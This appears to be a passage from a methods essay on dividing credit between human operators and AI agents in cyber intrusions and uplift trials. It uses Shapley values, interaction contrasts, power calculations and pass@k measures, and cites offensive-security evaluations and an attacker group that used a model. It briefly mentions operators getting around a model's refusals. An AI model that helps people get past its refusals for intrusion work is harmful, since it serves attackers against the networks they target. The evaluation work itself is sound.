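This gives v(H) = 0.08, v(A) = 0.38 and v(HA) = 0.53. If the operator joins first, the operator adds v(H). If the agent joins first, the operator adds v(HA) − v(A). The Shapley value is the average of the two, and the agent's works the same way:

operator's value = ½ [v(H) + v(HA) − v(A)] = ½ (0.08 + 0.15) = 0.115

agent's value = ½ [v(A) + v(HA) − v(H)] = ½ (0.38 + 0.45) = 0.415

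The two values sum to 0.53, so the operator gets about 22 percent of the credit and the agent 78 percent. The operator's value of 0.115 is also the effect "at the margins" that medical researchers calculate in factorial trials.

The operator's formula can be rearranged as

operator's value = v(H) + ½ [v(HA) − v(H) − v(A)]

The expression in brackets is the interaction contrast. Game theorists call it the pair's Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. A group's dividend is the value it creates beyond what its members and smaller subgroups create. Each player therefore gets their solo value plus half the dividend, here 0.08 + 0.035 for the operator and 0.38 + 0.035 for the agent.

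Since each gets half of the dividend, the gap between their credits is always pA minus pH, here 0.30. How well they work together doesn't affect which of them gets more credit. A larger dividend only moves their percentage shares closer to 50–50.

### What the four axioms require

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) lists as efficiency, null player, symmetry and linearity.

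Efficiency means that the credits add up to the whole gain, 0.53. Nobody gets credit for the 0.02 that the script would have achieved anyway.

Under the null-player axiom, a player who adds nothing to any set of players gets no credit. An operator who approves everything the agent proposes, and so has no effect on its success rate, gets zero credit only if they would also do no better than the script when working without the agent. If they would succeed 10 percent of the time on their own, 8 percentage points more than the script, their Shapley value is ½ (0.08 + 0) = 0.04. They would then get credit for a skill they never used in the joint attacks.

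Symmetry gives equal credit to players who add the same amount to every set. With two players, this happens when pH equals pA.

Linearity means that the value for a mixture of tasks is the average of the values for each task. If the operator's value is 0.20 on half of the challenges and 0.03 on the other half, it is 0.115 overall. Researchers can therefore calculate credit for each challenge separately and average the results, but they can't average percentage shares of credit in the same way.

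Efficiency is the most questionable of the four. It makes sense for money, because the payments to the players must add up to the amount available. But *Feature Importance* (2023), which examines Shapley values as a way to rank the variables in a statistical model, finds no clear reason to expect importance to be additive when variables interact. The same objection applies to causes. When an intrusion needs both players, its entire success depends on each of them, but efficiency and symmetry together give each only half the credit.

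### An operator who does harm can still get credit

Suppose the agent becomes better at working alone while the other three success rates stay the same.

| Agent alone (pA) | Operator effect | Operator's Shapley value | Agent's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.115 | 0.415 |
| 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.015 | 0.515 |
| 0.70 | −0.15 | −0.035 | 0.565 |

An operator can get positive Shapley credit even when adding them to the agent lowers the success rate. At a pA of 0.60, the operator lowers it by 5 percentage points, but the Shapley value averages that loss (−0.05) with what the operator would contribute without an agent (0.08). The credit turns negative only when the loss exceeds 0.08, which happens once pA passes 0.63.

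A negative value is more informative. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, take it to mean that a system performs better without the member that has the negative value. This is correct in this game as long as the operator alone does at least as well as the script, because the average can then be negative only if the operator effect is.

### Other ways to divide the gain

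The case for splitting the dividend equally is that all of it disappears if either player leaves. The four success rates give no reason to favour one player over the other. Other information might, such as which player would be harder to replace. Weighted versions of the Shapley value allow unequal splits by dropping symmetry.

In the running example, how the dividend is split hardly matters. The operator's share is 15 percent with none of the dividend and 28 percent with all of it. The split matters far more when the dividend is large. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same lung cancer rates for smoking and asbestos as VanderWeele and Knol. With those rates, the dividend is 69 percent of the joint effect. An equal split gives smoking 53 percent of the credit, but other splits could give it anything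 from 19 to 87 percent.

The table compares the Shapley value with three other rules, for the original agent and for the one that succeeds 60 percent of the time on its own.

| Rule | Operator (pA = 0.40) | Agent (pA = 0.40) | Operator (pA = 0.60) | Agent (pA = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.115 | 0.415 | 0.015 | 0.515 |
| Last-in | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| First-in | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
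| Proportional | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Last-in credit is the loss from removing one player from the full team. The operator's last-in credit is the operator effect, and the agent's is uplift. The two add up to 0.60, more than the team's total gain, because each includes the full dividend. Last-in credit also undervalues players who can replace each other. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that if two agents supply the same crucial input, removing either one changes little, so both seem unimportant.

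First-in credit is what each player achieves alone. It doesn't account for teamwork, so the operator gets 0.08 whether they help or hinder the agent.

Proportional division divides the whole gain in proportion to what each player gains alone. It gives the harmful operator about four times as much credit as the Shapley value does. It is also undefined when neither player can achieve anything alone, as when a novice directs a model whose refusals someone must get around.

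Researchers who know the real order of events could use that order instead of averaging. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares the two approaches for explaining why an outcome changed between two samples. The operator acts first by setting the goal, so a fixed order would give the operator 0.08 and the agent 0.45. But this credits the agent with everything the operator adds by steering it, which seems wrong for a study of operators.

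A final option is to report the dividend as a separate share. Epidemiologists sometimes split a joint effect this way, with one part for each cause alone and a third for their interaction. In the running example, 15 percent of the gain is due to the operator alone, 72 percent to the agent alone and 13 percent to the combination. The percentages look odd if the dividend is negative. At a pA of 0.60 they are 15, 109 and −25 (with rounding), but readers can see from the −25 that the two achieve less together than the sum of their separate gains. This three-part split is probably the best way to report credit when nothing requires a two-way split.

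### Credit for an intrusion that has already succeeded

The shares so far describe an average gain. Luo and colleagues instead ask how much responsibility each cause bears for an outcome that has occurred, such as lung cancer in a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. They give a cause all the responsibility if it alone made the difference. Each cause gets half if the disease needed both or if either would have been enough, and neither gets any if the disease would have occurred without either. Averaging over these possibilities gives smoking 52 percent of the responsibility, asbestos 46 percent and background factors about 3 percent.

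The formula equals each cause's Shapley value divided by the success rate of the operator and agent together. In the running example, it assigns 21 percent of the credit for a typical successful intrusion to the operator (0.115 / 0.55), 75 percent to the agent and 4 percent to neither.

We can't tell from the four rates how many of the successes needed both players, and in this example the figure could be anywhere from 13 to 27 percent. It doesn't affect the shares, because Luo and colleagues' rule treats successes that needed both players the same as successes that either could have achieved alone. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses data on a second outcome to estimate the missing figure for lung cancer, and concludes that about 71 percent of cases among people with both exposures needed both.

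These results assume that neither cause ever prevents the outcome, which is doubtful for operators. The shares also depend on a judgement about fairness. With the same cancer rates, smoking's share is 33 percent under a rule that assigns more to background vulnerability, about 62 percent under one that assigns more to smoking, and about 41 percent under one that assigns more to employers.

### How the baseline and the scale change the split

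Raising p0 lowers both players' credit by the same amount, so the player with less credit loses a larger proportion of it. If the script succeeded 10 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, the operator would get 0.075 and the agent 0.375, a split of 17 to 83.

The choice of replacement for a missing player matters more. Suppose that without this agent people would use last year's model, which succeeds 20 percent of the time alone and 30 percent with the operator. The new agent gets credit only for its improvement on the old one. The operator's value is ½ (0.10 + 0.15) = 0.125 out of a total of 0.35. Their share rises from 22 to 36 percent, even though the team and its success rate haven't changed.

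The operator's share also depends on the scale. It is 28 percent if v is the gain in log-odds instead of the difference in success rates. If the agent alone succeeds 70 percent of the time, the operator's credit is negative in success rates but 13 percent of the total in log-odds. The operator effect is negative on both scales. Changing the scale can therefore reverse the sign of a Shapley value, but it doesn't change whether the operator helps.

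### Counting the scaffold as a player

The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, and each could be treated as a separate player. The table gives hypothetical success rates for all eight combinations of person, model and scaffold. Without a person, the model and the scaffold are useless unless they are used together. A person can use the model through a chat window, or use the scaffold's tools without a model.

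| Players | Success rate | Worth (v) |
|---|---|---|
| None, model only, or scaffold only | 0.02 | 0 |
| Operator | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Operator and scaffold | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Operator and model | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Model and scaffold | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| All three | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Three players can join in six orders. The next table shows what each adds in each order.

| Order of joining | Operator | Model | Scaffold |
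|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, model, scaffold | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Operator, scaffold, model | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Model, operator, scaffold | 0.28 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model, scaffold, operator | 0.15 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Scaffold, operator, model | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Scaffold, model, operator | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The model gets 45 percent of the credit, the scaffold 28 percent and the operator 26 percent. The operator's share was 22 percent when the model and scaffold counted as one player, so counting them separately raised it without any change in what the operator did.

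Grouping the players differently has a much larger effect. The GTG-1002 attackers built their own scaffold, so the operator and the scaffold could reasonably be counted as one human player and the model as the other. The human side then gets ½ (0.10 + 0.53) = 0.315, or 59 percent, and the model gets 41 percent. The human share of credit for the same intrusions can therefore be 22 percent or 59 percent, depending on how the players are grouped.

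Operators can also take part to different degrees, from only approving actions to steering throughout. Game theorists call a game with several levels of participation a multichoice game. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) extends the measurement of interaction to such games. Its index could suit a study that varies how closely people supervise an agent.

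### Shapley credit among AI agents

Developers of multi-agent AI systems also have to divide credit, and some turned to Shapley values in 2025 and 2026. Yang and colleagues propose using them to train teams of language models. To estimate how a team would do without one member, they would replay a recorded run up to that member's first turn, then remove the member or replace it with a fixed substitute and let the others continue. They offer a theoretical framework and leave the experiments for later.

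The number of combinations doubles with each added agent, so an exact calculation soon requires too much computation. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, therefore estimates Shapley values from a random sample of combinations. This step is optional and intended for agents that interact strongly, since measuring each agent's effect separately may then be unfair.

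In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Shapley credit is useful in practice. Three agents running on GPT-5 discussed rare disease cases. The researchers used different credit rules to select the most valuable statements, turned these into written advice, and gave it to the agents in later cases. The system's top diagnosis was correct in 40 percent of cases when credit came from removing one agent at a time, 39 percent with a simpler rule based on scores for each statement, and 35 percent with Shapley credit. The correct disease was among the top ten about equally often under all three rules.

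Hu and colleagues found that Shapley credit tended to reward behaviour such as integrating other agents' comments, which helps a little in many combinations. Averaging over these combinations diluted the credit for the few decisive inferences. They recommend Shapley values when fairness matters most and the budget allows, and removing one agent at a time when precision and efficiency matter. The result is suggestive, but they estimated the Shapley values from a limited sample of orders, so noise may explain part of the gap. The test also measured whether the selected advice was useful, which is not quite the same as whether the credit was right.

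With only an operator and an agent, researchers can calculate Shapley values exactly from the four success rates, but the values still dilute credit for a decisive contribution. If one decision by the operator raises the success rate from 0 to 0.55, and the operator could achieve nothing without the agent, that decision has a Shapley value of 0.275, while its last-in credit is the full 0.55.

Jiang and colleagues avoid rerunning the system by using a language model to trace which agents' statements supported the final answer in a single recorded run. They then calculate Shapley values from that trace. On 50 medical questions, their ranking of three agents agreed well with the exact Shapley ranking (a correlation of 0.81), and their method needed 86 percent fewer calls to the model. Ranking the agents by removing one at a time agreed less well (0.58). However, they designed this test so that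 the agents worked independently, and an operator and an agent usually don't.

A method like this could be attractive for investigating real intrusions, where only logs are available. But in more complex systems, Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little content yet could make the whole system fail because they controlled a critical step. An operator who approves each stage of an attack is in a similar position, so a method that traces content could easily give them too little credit.

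### Which decisions a percentage can inform

A percentage split is useful for dividing a fixed total, such as prize money. If an operator and the company that supplies the agent agree to divide a contest prize according to what each contributed, Shapley values give them a consistent rule. Last-in credit would add up to more than the prize, and first-in credit would add up to less. The operator and the company would still have to agree beforehand on the baseline, the scale and the list of players.

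Credit percentages are a poor guide to whether to add or remove a participant. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a similar criticism of using Shapley values to explain predictions, because they do not show which change to a model's inputs would alter the prediction most when those inputs interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that the size of a Shapley value does not correspond to any tangible property. With two players it does have a concrete meaning, since 0.115 is the operator's average effect if a coin toss decides whether an agent is available, but hardly anyone has to make a decision under those conditions.

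The following two cases have exactly the same Shapley values.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (p0) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Human alone (pH) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Agent alone (pA) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Human directing agent (pHA) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Operator's share of credit | 22% | 22% |
| Operator effect | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Uplift | 0.45 | 0.25 |

A security company that uses an agent to test its clients' networks would find more ways in by keeping the operator in case 1 and by letting the agent work alone in case 2. It needs the operator effect to know which case it is in. An AI developer deciding whether to restrict the agent needs to know the uplift, because withholding the agent from these operators would prevent 45 successful intrusions per 100 attempts in case 1 but only 25 in case 2.

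## How many participants and runs are needed

The security company in the last example would have to estimate its operator effect from a limited number of attempts, and with too few, a helpful operator could look harmful by chance. The number it needs depends heavily on the quantity it wants to estimate. With the running example's success rates, roughly 20 people in each of two groups would be enough to detect the uplift of 0.45, but detecting the interaction contrast of 0.07 would take hundreds.

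### The variance of the interaction contrast

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the observed success rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. Variances add up whether researchers add independent rates or subtract them. The interaction contrast combines four rates, so its variance is

pHA(1 − pHA)/nHA + pH(1 − pH)/nH + pA(1 − pA)/nA + p0(1 − p0)/n0

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. In the running example, the four numerators are 0.2475, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.0196, which sum to 0.597. With 100 attempts per cell, the standard error is 0.077, which is larger than the contrast.

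A study's power is its chance of getting a statistically significant result when the effect is real. For 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The estimate needs 1.96 standard errors to reach significance, and the other 0.84 ensures that four studies in five clear that bar. The number of attempts per cell is therefore

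n = 2.8² × 0.597 / 0.07² ≈ 955

or about 3,820 in total.

The two cells without people are much easier to fill, as Sperisen and colleagues showed in their re-test. If researchers run the script and the agent almost without limit, the last two terms of the variance vanish, but the human cells still contribute 0.3375 of the original 0.597. Each human cell then needs about 540 attempts, or 1,080 people in total if each person makes one attempt. Assigning more people to the cell with the larger variance (about 636 directing the agent and 383 working alone) reduces the total by only about 60.

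### Four times the sample, or sixteen

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Andrew Gelman, 2023) explains why interactions need larger samples than main effects. Suppose N people are spread evenly over four cells, and outcomes in each cell have standard deviation σ. A main effect compares one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each of which uses only half the sample, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times as many people, and an interaction half as large needs sixteen times as many.

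Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. He has in mind a treatment that works fairly consistently, with an effect of, say, 25 in one group and 15 in the other, which gives an average effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. If the effects were 40 and 0, the interaction would be twice the average effect, and detecting it would require no extra people.

The factor also depends on how a main effect is defined. Gelman's main effect averages over both groups, but the operator effect compares two single cells. An interaction as large as a two-cell effect needs twice as many attempts per cell, and one half as large needs eight times as many. In the running example, the operator effect of 0.15 needs about 170 attempts per cell. The contrast is slightly less than half as large but needs 5.6 times as many attempts, rather than eight or more, because the script and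 the unaided person rarely succeed and so add little variance.

The research-methods blog Data Colada works through a similar case. If a study needs 100 people split between two cells to detect an effect, it needs 800 people split among four cells to show that a second factor reduces that effect by 70 percent.

Small studies of interactions are also misleading when they find a significant effect. Gelman calculates that a study with 80 percent power for a main effect has only 10 percent power for an interaction half as large, and that the significant estimates of that interaction will on average be more than three times too large. In the running example, with 39 attempts in each cell, the standard error of the contrast is 0.124 and the power is about 9 percent. The true contrast is 0.07, but an estimate would have to reach 0.24 in either direction to be significant, and about one in fifteen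 of the significant estimates would have the wrong sign.

Some researchers avoid the calculation by testing each group separately. Suppose an agent raises novices' success by 25 points and experts' by 10, each with a standard error of 10. The difference between the two effects is 15 points with a standard error of 14, which chance could easily produce. It would be a mistake to conclude that the agent helps novices more just because only their result is significant. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons why so many interaction studies seem to have worked.

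Medical trials have faced the same sample size problem. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* (Wolbers, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of two drug changes for tuberculous meningitis. The trial compared only the combination with standard treatment, which required 750 patients. Detecting each drug's separate contribution would have taken about 6,000, and showing that the two together worked no better than either alone would have taken 12,000.

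They also calculated that an undersized factorial trial, with 1,500 patients and two equally effective drugs, would have about a 50 percent chance of finding exactly one drug significant and a 25 percent chance of finding both. An intrusion study that is too small could likewise credit only the agent, even if the operator mattered just as much. Most factorial trials aren't designed to test for interactions. In a review cited by Walter and Belo, 82 percent of 44 factorial trials used the design mainly to test two treatments on one sample of patients.

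### Why repeated runs do not replace new tasks

All these figures assume that attempts are independent. Repeated runs on one task are not, because they share that task's difficulty. With J tasks and m runs of each, the variance of an agent's average success rate is

T/J + W/(J × m)

where T is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term.

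Suppose the agent's true success rate averages 0.40 across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then T is 0.09 and W is 0.15.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (points) | Standard error if all runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Someone who treated the 20,000 runs in the third row as independent would report an error about twenty times too small. Spreading 200 runs over 200 tasks is better than making 20,000 runs on 20. (If the researchers care only about those 20 tasks, T drops out and the small error is correct, but few people want to know about 20 particular exercises.)

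*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between runs of the same task. The software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for it by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

Using the same tasks in every condition helps, because a task that is hard in all four cells lowers all four rates, and much of that effect cancels in the contrast. T then becomes the variance of the contrast across tasks. If the contrast has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, detecting an average contrast of 0.07 takes at least 64 tasks, even with unlimited participants and runs.

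### What a trial of 157 people can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance of finding, here 80 percent. The table gives it in percentage points for different group sizes.

| People per group | Difference between two groups, rates near 50% | Difference between two groups, lower rate 10% | Interaction contrast in four groups, rates near 50% |
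|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 51 | 89 |
| 50 | 28 | 22 | 40 |
| 78 | 22 | 17 | 32 |
| 200 | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| 500 | 9 | 6 | 13 |

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues had about 78 participants in each of two groups. When success rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is 8 points, so a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more. The 18-point uplift they estimated for novices on the easiest attack chain is smaller than that, and the estimate used only some of the participants.

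The suggestion that novices gained more than technical participants (18 points against 5) depends on an interaction effect, the difference in uplift between the two skill tiers. If half the participants had come from each tier, a trial of this size could have reliably detected only a difference of about 45 points or more, and the observed difference was 13.

Other uplift studies are mostly no larger. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, discussed 16 such studies with the people who ran them. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, which is enough to detect a difference of about 27 percentage points between two equal groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists earlier studies of weapons-related tasks, including one by OpenAI with 100 people and two by Anthropic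 with 30 and 8. None of these three found a significant uplift, but they were too small to detect any but a very large one.

### Reading an insignificant result

An insignificant result means the data are compatible with no effect, and the confidence interval shows what other effects they are compatible with. Suppose two studies find insignificant operator effects, one with an interval from −2 to +3 points and the other from −20 to +25. A company that would keep its operators only for a gain of at least 5 points can act on the first result but learns almost nothing from the second.

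*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports completion by 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut novices' chances by three quarters or multiplied them by 2.6. In percentage points, the interval is roughly −10 to +7, which rules out the gain of about 22 points (from 18.8 to 40.4 percent) that the researchers had planned for. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large absolute gain, but it leaves the ratio very uncertain.

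The sample gave the trial 90 percent power at the success rates the researchers expected. But novices succeeded far less often than the researchers, or the experts and forecasters they surveyed, had predicted. At the success rate observed without AI, the trial had only 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Intrusion researchers also risk low power if they choose challenges that are too hard, and a larger pilot would reduce that risk.

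The trial also tested whether the effect of AI on one task varied with participants' reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI. It found no significant interaction, but with 153 people it could have missed quite large ones.

### Getting more from the same people

Testing only the operator effect, without the interaction, reduces the number of participants needed the most. If cheap runs have already established pA, about 86 people directing the agent are enough to detect the running example's operator effect of 0.15. A study with all 157 of RAND's participants in that role could detect an effect of about 11 percentage points, half the smallest effect the two-group trial could detect, but it couldn't estimate uplift.

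Each participant can also attempt more tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had only 57 participants, but each worked on many tasks. The benefit is limited because one person's results are correlated. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.3, ten tasks are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent attempts. The 540 people per cell then fall to about 200, and no number of tasks would bring the figure below 162. A mixed-effects model accounts for this correlation but doesn't add information.

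Adjusting for prior skill reduces the number of participants needed by less when the outcome is a single yes-or-no result than when it is a score over many challenges. The correlation between the skill measure and a yes-or-no result may well be only 0.3, in which case the adjustment would reduce the number needed from 540 to about 490.

When few people finish, partial credit for each completed stage is more informative than success alone. In the biology trial, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and a model of how far people progressed put the probability that AI helped at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. But the group was behind at the final step of one task. People can progress further without completing an intrusion, so studies should report partial credit alongside intrusion success, not in place of it.

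Bayesian shrinkage combines an estimate with a prior judgement about plausible effects. Suppose a study with 39 attempts per cell finds a contrast of 0.25, and the researchers expected beforehand that contrasts would usually be within 0.20 of zero (a normal prior with standard deviation 0.10). The combined estimate is about 0.10, with a 95 percent range from −0.05 to 0.25. Shrinkage makes a small study less likely to report a greatly exaggerated effect, but the estimate then depends partly on the prior. Gelman notes that the factor of 16 does not in general apply to such estimates.

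The biology researchers used a related method to pool the results of their five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

Researchers can also pool data across trials. Four trials with 240 attempts per cell would together reach the 955 attempts per cell that the contrast requires, provided they used comparable tasks and success criteria. Paskov and colleagues recommend relying on several studies with different designs. But AI models change between trials, so a pooled estimate may average over agents of very different ability.

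### Rich description or formal inference

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical power at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience had three days to get bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five with ChatGPT and the internet finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. With groups of five, this gap of 40 percentage points is far from statistically significant. It would have to be at least 80 points to reach significance.

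Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for "description over power". They think a formal test would not make sense because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcome is too hard to measure. They also say that regulators and developers do not currently face a go/no-go decision that depends on one answer. They would rather record which mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the AI. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This suggested that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment, as a possible safeguard.

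*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, effect sizes with confidence intervals, and a sample size calculated in advance. Its reasons are that researchers have many choices in how to analyse their data, that early studies set precedents for a young field, and that the results inform deployment decisions, so a false positive could do lasting damage.

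The stricter threshold raises the 955 attempts per cell to about 1,620, and the 540 in each human cell to about 920. The guidelines also tell researchers to allow about four times the sample for an interaction, which is optimistic because it is enough only if the interaction is as large as the main effect. The guidelines acknowledge that some teams will find these demands hard to meet and that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

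The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. The guidelines treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence rather than a pass/fail threshold, and recommend using chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain the results. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better and suggest that a consortium could run them. Their rule of thumb would require 100 people in the AI group if a determined attacker had a 1 percent chance of giving up after a failure. They hope a group of this size would capture uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time, but more than a third of such studies would miss it entirely.

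The case for statistical inference is stronger when the claim is about an average. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and description alone cannot establish that operators add 15 points. But Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that a significance test is of little use in a study of ten people. Gelman similarly advises researchers whose studies have 10 percent power to forget about statistical significance and accept the uncertainty. A small intrusion study can still show how an operator rescued a particular run, and it can report its success rates with their wide intervals so that later studies can pool them.

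## Telling added capability from added reliability

An operator who rescues a failing run may have done something the agent could never have done, or may only have done something the agent would have managed on another try. The operator effect of 0.15 in the running example could come from either. The difference matters to a patient attacker, because a short program can restart an agent a hundred times but can't supply an ability the agent lacks.

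Comparing an agent's success rate on each task with and without an operator distinguishes added capability from added reliability. Each attempt is a fresh run with a fixed limit on time or tokens. The operator adds capability if the agent never solves the task alone within a stated number of attempts but sometimes solves it with the operator. The operator adds reliability if the agent can already solve the task alone but succeeds in a larger share of attempts with the operator.

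Reliability in this sense applies only to tasks the agent can solve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead measures outcome consistency, which is whether an agent gets the same result each time, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

### What ten attempts can replace

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

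and the chance that all k succeed is

p^k

Evaluators measure capability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent working alone might succeed on 30 percent of its attempts at a task, and an operator might raise this to 90 percent.

| | Agent alone | With operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 0.30 | 0.90 |
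| At least one success in ten | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Success in all ten | 0.000006 | 0.35 |

Ten unaided attempts by the agent are more likely to produce a success than one attempt with the operator, so the operator has reduced the number of retries needed without adding capability. But an attacker who has to succeed every time can't rely on retries, which makes the operator very valuable to them.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats pass@k as a measure of capability and pass^k as a measure of reliability. In its example, an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) and a 34 percent chance of three in a row (pass^3). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) takes a wide gap between the two measures as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration. It also criticises the many papers that report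 only the single-attempt rate, often from one run per task, which can't show whether an agent that failed would fail again.

Putting an observed success rate straight into the pass@k formula underestimates pass@k on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate, the share of all possible sets of k observed runs that contain a success. With three successes in ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no success, so the estimate for five attempts is 0.92, compared with 0.83 from the direct formula. The unbiased method needs at least k runs, so ten runs can't give an estimate for fifty attempts.

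An operator's worth can also be stated in equivalent attempts, meaning the number of unaided attempts that would give the same chance of success as one attempt with the operator:

k = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

The operator who raises the success rate from 0.30 to 0.90 is worth 6.5 attempts by the agent alone. An operator who achieves 0.90 is worth 3.3 attempts if the agent alone succeeds half the time, 22 if it succeeds 10 percent of the time, and 229 if it succeeds 1 percent of the time. If the agent alone never succeeds, no number of attempts is enough. An operator who lowers the agent's success rate is worth less than one attempt. The difference between added capability and added reliability is therefore gradual, and where to draw the line depends on how many attempts are available. If only 20 are available, an operator worth 229 has in practice made a new task possible.

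### The same average from two different operators

Equivalent attempts are meaningful only for a single task. The running example's rates of 0.40 and 0.55 would give 1.6 attempts, but that assumes the agent has a 40 percent chance of solving each task. If it always solves 40 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying doesn't help, and the operator's entire effect is added capability.

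The table shows 20 hypothetical tasks on which the agent averages 0.40. Two operators each raise the average to 0.55.

| Tasks | Agent alone | With operator X | With operator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 the agent never solves | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8 it sometimes solves | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 6 it usually solves | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average, one attempt | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average, at least one success in ten | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

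On a single attempt the operators look identical. Over ten attempts, X adds nothing, while Y adds 30 points.

Two reports by the security firm Irregular allow a rough version of this analysis for AI models. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28 percent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, solved 9 of 10, with an average of 59 percent. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, the average success rate on the scenarios each model solved at least once rose from 44 to 66 percent. Both capability and reliability seem to have improved.

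A model can also solve more tasks at least once but have a lower average success rate. On Irregular's set of 22 shorter challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of them at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved only 20, but GPT-6 Astra had the higher average success rate in all three categories when Irregular compared the models. A different number of attempts could explain this, since extra attempts raise the count of tasks solved at least once without raising the average.

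### Why "never solves" can't be proved

If an agent fails a task 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 10 percent, because an agent with that rate would produce 30 straight failures about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, it would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts. Ruling out a success rate above 1 percent by the same standard takes about 300 straight failures.

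Published evaluations use far fewer attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 71 CTF challenges that models had attempted five times each at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results from ten attempts per model on *The Last Ones*, one of its cyber ranges, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint tests in which several governments made ten attempts per task and extrapolated to larger numbers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports success within three attempts, and Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a public leaderboard, uses three runs per challenge.

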